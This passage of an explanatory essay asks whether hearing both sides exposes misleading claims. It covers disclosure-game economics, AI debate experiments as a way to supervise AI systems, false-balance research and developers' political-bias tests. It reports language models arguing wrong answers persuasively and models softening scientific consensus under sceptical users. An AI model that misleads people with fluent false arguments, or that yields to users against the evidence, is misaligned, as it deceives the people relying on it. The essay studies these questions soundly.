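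Covert propagandists are unlikely to label their posts, and authorities would have to identify them before fining them. Honest publishers can avoid the label by checking their facts, which may be the rule's most useful effect. If the imaginary city were in the EU, a campaign that properly checked its leaflet would have to remove the false claim about total jobs. The claim about restaurants would pass a fact-check, and the campaign could publish it without a label.

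## Does hearing the other side expose a misrepresentation?

An opponent of the wage increase could do what the fact-check did not do and tell voters about the shops. Gretz and colleagues were relying on something like this when they wrote that their system can argue both sides, so that if one side is misrepresented, "it would be easily uncovered". Their argument seems to need four premises:

1. Somebody makes the opposing case.
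2. The people who saw the misleading claim also see that case.
3. The opposing case contains the information that exposes the misrepresentation.
4. Those people can tell which side is right.

If any of these premises is false, the misrepresentation can persist. A tool that writes claims for both sides makes the opposing case easier to produce, but by itself it does little to make the other three true.

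### What a two-sided generator provides

A language model can draft replies to the leaflet about restaurant jobs, but the person running the model may not want them. A campaigner who wants to mislead voters can generate claims for both sides and print only those that support one, so voters don't see the rest.

A user who wants both sides may get an uneven mixture. The IBM filter keeps the seven highest-scoring texts out of every 20 on a topic, and it does not score them by stance. If each text were equally likely to support or oppose the proposal, all seven would be on the same side for about one topic in 64. If each text had an 80% chance of taking one particular side, this would happen for about one topic in five. Gretz and colleagues reported a single combined figure for texts that took either side, so their results don't show how even the split was.

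The model also writes each claim from the topic alone, not as a reply to another claim. One generated claim was that a lottery could drive away investment, and the closest newspaper claim was that a lottery could bring in significant revenue. Both could be true, so reading the newspaper claim doesn't help a reader judge the generated one. Other pairs conflict more directly, such as the claims that natural gas is good for the environment and that it is bad for the environment. A reader who sees both learns that people disagree, but gets no help in deciding who is right.

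A single model may also argue one side more persuasively than the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, identified the answers that four language models consistently gave to 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had the models debate those questions before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended their usual answers. When they spoke in turn, the judge also favoured whichever model spoke second. But when another AI judge compared written arguments from the same model, it rated those against the model's usual answer as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. A user who judged the two cases only by how well they were written might therefore not notice that one was less persuasive.

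### Why rivals might bring out the truth

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of the belief that open argument exposes error. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. He added that even if the opinion is entirely wrong, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view.

Mill thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them as well as they can. He thought a teacher's summary of the other side was not enough. A program that writes both cases on request is closer to the teacher. Mill also doubted that debate would convert committed partisans, and thought it often made them more extreme. He expected it to help the calmer people listening.

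Economists have since worked out more exact conditions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studied people who each want to influence a decision and can provide verifiable information about it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the central result as being that the truth is fully revealed if, whatever it is, at least one of the parties wants it known.

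Suppose that two campaigners in the imaginary city, one for another wage increase and one against it, both know all the employment figures. They may withhold facts but may not lie. A voter wants to know how total employment has changed since the first increase, and assumes that employment is unchanged in any industry that neither campaigner mentions.

The supporter discloses the 300 extra restaurant jobs and stops there, so the voter's estimate is +300. The opponent wants a lower estimate and discloses the 800 lost shop jobs. The estimate becomes

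300 − 800 = −500,

which is correct. The opponent will also mention the stadium, because otherwise the voter might credit the restaurant jobs to the higher wage. The supporter will mention the 20,000 workers whose pay rose, which is a good argument for the policy even though it doesn't affect the job count.

The same reasoning works for any set of figures. The opponent can lower an estimate that is too high by disclosing everything, and the supporter can do the same to raise one that is too low. One of them therefore gains by saying more unless the voter's estimate is right. This means that paltering, or misleading with true statements, fails against a well-informed rival, although it gets past most fact-checking software.

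A shrewd voter might not need to hear from the opponent. Suppose the voter knows that the supporter has the figure for shops, and that it lies between 1,000 jobs lost and 1,000 gained. If the supporter doesn't mention shops, the voter assumes the worst, a loss of 1,000, so a supporter whose figure is a loss of 800 does better by admitting it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the person deciding is this sophisticated and well informed. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

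Most people who pick up a campaign leaflet do not know which figures the campaign has but left out. They depend on a rival who knows the missing facts and is willing and able to publish them.

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition keeps information hidden instead. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Each can offer patients a test for whether its own drug will work for them, but cannot test the other company's drug. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well.

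| | Company B offers no test | Company B offers a test |
|---|---|---|
| Company A offers no test | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A offers a test | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Two rival drug companies can each offer a test that shows whether its own drug will help a patient. Each sells more without a test, whatever the other does, because most patients who take one learn that the drug won't help them. So neither offers a test, even though both would sell more if both did. The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other would rather hide. Campaigners who promote their own policies without examining their opponents' claims may leave voters as uninformed as these patients.

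The model in *Competition in Persuasion* also assumes that nobody can drown out a rival's information with useless messages, which looks doubtful when an AI can make claims faster than an opponent can answer them. Finding and publishing facts also takes work. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure takes effort or money, adding a sender can leave the audience worse off, because each sender has less reason to disclose when it expects the others to disclose more.

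### When the advocates can invent evidence

Now suppose the supporter can lie. The supporter repeats the true figure for restaurants and adds that shops gained 800 jobs, citing a report that a language model made up. The opponent again discloses that shops lost 800. The voter has now heard the opposing case, including the decisive figure, but this no longer settles the matter because the voter can't tell the real number from the invented one.

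Let q be the probability that the voter gives to the opponent's figure, and 1 − q the probability for the supporter's. The voter's estimate of the total change in jobs is

300 − 800q + 800(1 − q) = 1,100 − 1,600q.

A voter who thinks the two are equally likely to be right has q = 0.5 and estimates +300. The estimate was the same before anybody mentioned shops, so the lie has completely cancelled the effect of the opponent's true information. At q = 0.9 the estimate is −340, and it reaches the correct −500 only at q = 1.

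Lying also pressures the honest side to exaggerate. To bring an undecided voter back to −500, the opponent would have to claim that shops lost 2,400 jobs, three times the real number. If both sides exaggerate and the voter averages their claims, the voter's estimate depends on who exaggerates more.

The opponent can do better by raising q. A link to the city's employment statistics, which the voter can open, might raise it almost to 1. A reputation for accuracy, or a penalty that makes campaigners afraid to invent figures, might do the same. These all help the voter verify a claim or decide whom to trust, which a second fluent argument from the same language model does not.

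### How people judge AI debates

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Every judge in the experiments sees both cases, so the experiments test whether the opposing case contains the right information and whether the judge recognises it.

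Most of these studies compare debate with a single-adviser condition, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. This condition is a fair model of someone who sees one side's leaflet and doesn't know whether to trust it. It is less useful for judging whether a debate is better than reading a reliable source.

In an early success for debate, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people, mostly experienced student debaters, argue over questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Debaters could write what they liked, but the software highlighted genuine quotations from the story, so neither side could pass off an invented quotation as real. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single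 human adviser.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 gave less than half as much new quoted evidence per round as the human debaters and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at lying, since judges who had it as their only adviser were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that later models argue false positions much better.

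The mistakes in the human debates show how a misrepresentation can mislead a judge even when a skilled debater argues the other side. Judges reached only about two dozen wrong verdicts, some of which had more than one cause. In 46% of them, the honest debater did not cite important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. When the judge heard from a single adviser instead, the most common problem was failing to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence (52% of mistakes).

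Nobody has a strong prior opinion about the plot of an unfamiliar story, so the study provides little evidence about contested topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested COVID-19, a subject on which people did have such opinions. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as one about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones.

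Each judge first rated a claim true or false. GPT-4o then argued about it for three rounds, either as two opposing debaters or as a single adviser, and the judge could ask questions. In both conditions, GPT-4o had relevant sources to cite. The table shows how often the judges were correct before and after the three rounds, based on 448 sessions in each condition.

| Judges | Two AIs debating | One AI adviser |
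|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. However, the debates themselves improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantage was smaller among sceptics because the single adviser seemed to make them more accurate and clearly made people with mainstream views less accurate.

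The harm came mainly from wrong advisers who contradicted judges who had been right. In those 140 sessions, 49.3% of judges stayed with the right answer. Among judges with mainstream views, 39.5% did. When right advisers contradicted judges who had been wrong, 74.7% of the judges changed to the right answer.

Debate was better at preserving right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Among judges with mainstream views, about 87% of those who were right at the start of a debate were still right at the end, while about 43% of those who were wrong changed their minds. These figures fit the idea that an opponent can counter a false argument. But they don't show that misrepresentation is "easily uncovered", since three in ten judgments were still wrong after three rounds of argument with sources and a chance to ask questions.

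Many of the judges who were wrong were also too confident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, so debate reduced overconfidence. Some overconfidence remained, since someone who was right as often as the debate judges and always claimed 70% confidence would have scored about 0.21.

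A newer study with a stronger model found the same pattern. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one or both answers to a narrower question.

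The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no clear change. The improvement after debate is large, but people were still not clearly more accurate than guessing. The debate percentages correspond to about 92 people, so the 95% confidence interval for 57.6% is roughly 47% to 68%, and guessing between two possible answers would give 50%.

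Combining several people's judgments helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read the same debate and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%. If these results carry over to politics, a debate could improve a majority decision even when it leaves many individual voters mistaken.

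Rhetoric can also pull a verdict away from the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Techniques such as jargon, extra length and faulty logic moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers selected debates in which these techniques had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

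### Software as the judge

A platform could also give both cases to another language model and ask which is right. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o chose correctly 69.8% of the time, about as often as people did (70.1%). Its accuracy was 78.5% when it was instructed to play one of the human judges, with that person's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew which part it was playing.

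Carro and colleagues got less consistent results. Most of the large models already answered most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Small models are the cheapest for a platform to run on every post.

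The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a mistaken belief, and hearing both sides did not always correct it. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models both to keep to an assigned perspective and to change their answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction. Still, a platform would need to test its own model before using it as a judge, especially on topics where the model might already be wrong.

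### Readers who already have a view

People often favour one side of a contested topic before they hear the other. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty descriptions of two studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. Each group found the study that agreed with its view more convincing. After reading about both studies, the two groups reported holding their original views more strongly.

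Later work supports the finding about how people rate evidence. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) found that people's prior beliefs influenced their ratings of everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

The formula for the imaginary voter shows how the same information can move people's estimates apart. Suppose one voter trusts the supporter and gives the opponent's figure for shops only a 20% chance of being right, while a second voter gives it 90%. Before anyone mentions shops, both estimate that the city gained 300 jobs. After they hear the same two contradictory figures, the first voter's estimate rises to +780 and the second's falls to −340. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and their estimates differ only because they believe different people.

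This kind of polarisation may not be common, however. Participants in the 1979 experiment judged how far their own views had moved, and people may not do this accurately. Guess and Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments and found no evidence that opposing information made people hold their views more strongly. Also, if people mostly used debates to confirm what they already thought, COVID-19 sceptics should have gained less than people with mainstream views, but the two groups gained about the same.

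People can therefore rate an opposing argument harshly and still move a little towards it. How far they move probably depends on whether they can check the argument. The judges in the COVID-19 study could ask questions and see references to sources, while someone who reads leaflets from two campaigns has to rely more on which campaign they trust.

Hearing both sides may also make people change their minds less. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed with them or gave a balanced view. Of those whose chatbot disagreed, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. Each group had fewer than 30 people. A third of those whose chatbot agreed with them also changed their opinion, so some of the changes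 may have had little to do with opposing arguments. The experiment did not measure whether the changes were improvements.

### Competing frames

Sometimes two campaigns agree on the facts but compete over which ones matter. Political scientists call this framing. One leaflet might present a higher minimum wage as fairness to 20,000 workers, and another as a threat to small shops. Both can be accurate, so reading one doesn't show that the other is false.

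Hearing both frames can still help. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard only one frame tended to move towards it, while people who heard two opposing frames gave answers that fitted their own general values more closely. That may be the best result to hope for on a question of values.

Chong and Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), found that the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it. A frame's strength is how persuasive people find it, and a misleading frame can be persuasive. If a campaign answers "300 new restaurant jobs" with a table of employment by industry, the table may be better evidence but less persuasive.

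Timing also matters. In later experiments for *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the most recent one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

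The AI debate experiments presented both cases in one sitting, and the conspiracy experiments gave their corrections immediately. Voters in a real campaign rarely see both sides so close together. A voter might read about the restaurants in September, think the argument through and make up their mind, then give little weight to the figures for shops when a second leaflet arrives in October.

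## When showing both sides misleads

Voters who see both leaflets together may still be misled if the two cases look equally strong but the evidence strongly favours one. Presenting positions this way is called false balance, and critics have long accused journalists of it. Software that argues either side on request makes false balance easy to produce, because it can write as many fluent claims for a weak position as for a strong one.

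### When equal treatment is fair

People usually deserve to hear both sides of a dispute over values, because evidence alone can't settle it. They usually deserve to hear both sides of a factual question too if it still divides experts. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) argues that balance reduces bias only if both positions have equal evidence behind them. Whether the evidence is equal depends on the exact question.

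*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports that about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A programme with one scientist on each side makes this look like an even split. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, the psychologist David Rapp offers a comparison: if 99 doctors said you needed surgery to save your life and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99.

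Whether to tax carbon is harder to classify, because it combines a question about costs with a question about values. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, reports the votes of a panel of economists from leading American universities. Of those who gave an opinion, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain, and 2% disagreed. Giving both sides equal time on that claim would be false balance. But someone can accept the claim and still oppose the tax, for example because they think poorer drivers would bear too much of the cost, so both sides deserve a hearing on whether to have the tax.

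The same panel was divided on whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job: 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. Equal time is fair here, although a debate between two confident economists would leave out the panelists who were uncertain. In the imaginary city, it would be fair to debate the likely effect of another increase on employment, but not whether the city has more jobs than a year ago, because employment records show that.

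### What opposing quotations do to readers

Koehler tested whether quoting one expert from each side distorts people's picture of expert opinion even when they have the exact figures. In the main experiment, 402 Americans each saw one economic statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About half also read two short comments, labeled as coming from an economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

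Participants then estimated how far the panel agreed. One question asked for the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. The correct answer comes from adding the squares of the three shares. For the carbon tax it is

0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87,

and for the minimum wage it is about 0.35.

People who read the comments saw less difference between the issues on which economists agreed and those on which they were divided. Most of the change came from the issues with strong agreement, where the comments made economists seem more divided than they were. Readers were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those issues to guide government policy.

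The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax argued that both approaches were ineffective, not that fuel-economy rules were cheaper. Most of the panel (86%) agreed with another statement, that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers. The dissenting economist called this "probably a good policy" but pointed out that some people would lose. A reader could easily take either comment as a sign of a deeper factual dispute than the panel really had.

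Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films, and some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. The excerpts made it harder to tell acclaimed films from films that had divided the critics. The effect was small. In one experiment, people estimated an acclaimed film's score at an average of 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them. The effect was larger when people had to rate each excerpt, which suggests that quotations do more harm when readers pay attention to them.

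It isn't clear why the quotations have this effect. People may not take into account that the dissenter was chosen for disagreeing. Two opposing comments may also lead them to think experts are evenly split, or make them feel less certain.

### Telling people where the evidence lies

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which describes where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. It still allows for the minority view but labels it as a minority view.

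*When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) tested weight-of-evidence statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading contrarian views lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. The estimates did not fall among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific view.

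Cook and colleagues gave 714 Americans different combinations of texts, with the information placed before the balanced article, and asked what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The balanced article was an invented news story in which some scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and others rejected it. The warning explained how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to make scientists look divided.

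| What people read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| None of these texts | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then balanced article | 70.0% |
| Statement that 97% agree, then balanced article | 86.1% |
| Statement and warning, then balanced article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, and by more among strong supporters of free markets. The warning cancelled this drop. The 97% statement had a much larger effect on the estimate, but it had just told people the answer to the question, so part of the effect may have come from people remembering the figure. Neither the article nor the statement had a clear effect on whether people themselves accepted human-caused warming, and the article had no clear effect on their support for climate policies.

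These results are compatible with Koehler's because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who saw only exact figures with people who also saw quotations, and found that the quotations distorted judgement. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the 97% statement without the balanced article, so the article may still have lowered the estimates of people who read both. A weight-of-evidence statement can more than make up for false balance without removing its effect.

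Television producers might try to show the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the better-supported side. Schmid and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 887 participants, nearly all students at German universities. Participants watched a mock discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease, where opponents of vaccination attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities. In every experiment, the discussion made participants less willing to be vaccinated.

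Having five advocates of vaccination and one opponent, instead of three of each, did not reliably reduce the damage, even when all the guests spoke. Five out of six is only 83% agreement, which may be too weak a signal. The advocates also all worked for the same agency, so viewers may not have seen them as independent.

Viewers' intention to be vaccinated fell less when an advocate replied to the opponents' arguments. A short explanation of false balance before the discussion also protected intentions, but less. In the two larger experiments, the reply accounted for about 8% and 13% of the variation in how intentions changed, after allowing for the other factors, and the explanation for about 4% and 2%. This partly supports the both-sides argument, because a direct reply helped most. But the benefit depended on the advocates replying, and the researchers had given them good replies.

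Neither Cook and colleagues nor Schmid and colleagues tested their warnings before a debate in which both sides deserved equal time. A general warning about false balance might lead viewers of a minimum-wage debate to dismiss whichever economist they thought was in the minority, even though the panel was almost evenly split.

### Who judges the weight

The main objection to weight-of-evidence statements is that somebody has to judge the weight, and may judge it wrongly. Supporters reply that journalists don't have to decide what is true, only to find out what most experts think and report it. That is easier, but journalists can still get it wrong.

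Showing both sides can mislead when people without relevant expertise are counted as experts. An American petition against the scientific consensus on climate change has more than 31,000 signatures from people with science degrees. Cook and colleagues point out that over 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science, and that they make up only about 0.3% of Americans who have earned science degrees since 1970. In an experiment with 392 people, those who read about the petition estimated scientific agreement at 44.5% on average, compared with 54.5% among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The petition did clearly have a worse effect on strong supporters of free markets than on other people.

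Another mistake is to treat a consensus on one question as a consensus on a different one. A campaigner might report the economists' vote on the cost of cutting emissions as "93% of economists want a carbon tax", which the panel never said.

The majority of experts can also be wrong, which was part of Mill's case for letting unpopular opinions be heard. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before new evidence persuaded them in the 1960s. A weight-of-evidence statement from the 1930s would have described expert opinion correctly but misled readers about whether continents move.

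These are good reasons to state the weight of each position carefully, but they don't make equal time a safer choice. An editor who gives two positions equal time has also judged their weight, and has chosen which two to include. Readers can at least check a statement that gives the figures, names the group of experts and repeats the exact question, which they can't do with "experts say". They can see that 38% of a panel agreed and 36% disagreed, and a later vote can replace the old one.

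### Developers' tests of even-handedness

A chatbot faces the same choice whenever someone asks it about a contested topic. Companies are under pressure to show that their models treat political sides fairly. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that an American executive order in July 2025 sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use.

Anthropic's test of paired political requests measures even-handedness as well as refusals and mentions of opposing views. For even-handedness, a grading model checks whether the two responses in a pair are equally detailed and engaged. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue first that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini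 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

The choice of grader affects such scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of responses that Claude marked as uneven when GPT-5 did not, perhaps because Claude gave more weight to whether the two had similar substance. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic also acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

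Anthropic's three measures do not include accuracy, so a model could score well by writing two equally polished essays even if one were full of invented statistics. Even-handedness between two essays is also different from balance within one answer. Someone who asks for an essay on one side usually knows that it is one-sided, while someone who asks whether the law improved healthcare wants to know which side the evidence favours.

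OpenAI's test is closer to that second situation. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically slanted, on 100 topics. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving personal political opinions, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier OpenAI models but still showed moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts.

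Inaccuracy isn't among the five faults either. But OpenAI counts unequal coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so a model need not create false balance by giving climate contrarians half of its answer. The grader still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is the same judgement about weight that journalists have to make.

### Training models to treat both sides alike

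In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be consistent. They compiled 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to praise and criticise each topic. They scored whether the tone and framing were similar across a pair and, separately, whether the model did what the user asked, with specific evidence and without refusing, lecturing or hedging heavily.

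Both scores are needed because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its score for similar framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The training used about 1,000 prompts. For neutral requests such as "Tell me about" a topic, a judging model compared each answer with two examples, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The reward was

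(score for balance) × (score for helpfulness).

An answer got 4 points for balance if it fell midway between the examples, 2 if it was slightly slanted and 1 if it was strongly slanted. It got 3 points for helpfulness if it was substantive, 1 if it was evasive and 0 if it was useless. The two scores were multiplied, so a balanced, substantive answer got 12 points and a balanced but evasive one got 4.

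Training raised the framing score of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. It also raised the model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. Most of the larger models Phan and colleagues tried scored between 82% and 91% on that test, though Grok 4.3 scored only 53%.

Neither consistency score measures accuracy. The helpfulness judge gives higher scores to responses that cite named studies and statistics, but does not check them. Phan and colleagues list false balance as one of 38 manipulation techniques, but their framing score depends on differences between two responses, so a model that used false balance equally on both topics might lose no points.

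Equal treatment suits some of Phan and colleagues' pairs better than others. It makes sense for Christianity and Islam, but accurate answers about veganism and the carnivore diet, another pair, should differ if the medical evidence on the two diets differs. The midpoint between two slanted texts may not match the evidence either. Phan and colleagues argue that their method leaves consensus positions alone, but confirming this would take a separate test of factual accuracy.

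### Balance in conversation

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* examines how balanced answers affect users. One of its three chatbots, all built on GPT-3.5, answered every argument with one point for and one against. The researchers chose the question of whether economic growth helps to protect the environment because it has no definitive answer, so equal treatment was reasonable. The study measured opinion change, trust and conversational style, but not accuracy.

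People trusted the chatbot that always disagreed less than they trusted the balanced one or the one that always agreed. The researchers counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change of opinion. That move might be a sign of open-mindedness on this topic, but it would be a mistake on a settled question. A chatbot that always gave one point on each side would encourage that mistake.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether models give up a settled position when a user doubts it. The study collected 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small, freely available models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The questions stayed the same while the user's attitude ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical.

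The models did not generally respond to sceptical users with false balance. On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Mistral may have stayed steady only because it did not detect the user's doubt. Its internal signals distinguished neutral users from sceptical ones only 72% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two.

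There were exceptions. Llama became slightly weaker at rebutting vaccine myths when the user was sceptical. It also stated scientific facts about climate change less firmly over five turns of growing pressure, although it corrected myths more firmly. Qwen weakened the most overall. A single-question test would have missed these changes.

Of these chatbot studies, Cheon's comes closest to measuring accuracy, because it scores answers against a known scientific consensus. But it mainly counts phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two sides, and an answer can assert the consensus firmly and still get the details wrong. The models it tested are also much smaller and older than those most people now use.

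Developers could test for false balance more directly by asking chatbots questions for which counts of expert opinion have been published, then having readers estimate from the answers how the experts split. After reading a good answer to the panel's carbon-tax question, readers would give a figure near 93%. After a good answer to its minimum-wage question, they would think that economists were divided and that many were unsure.
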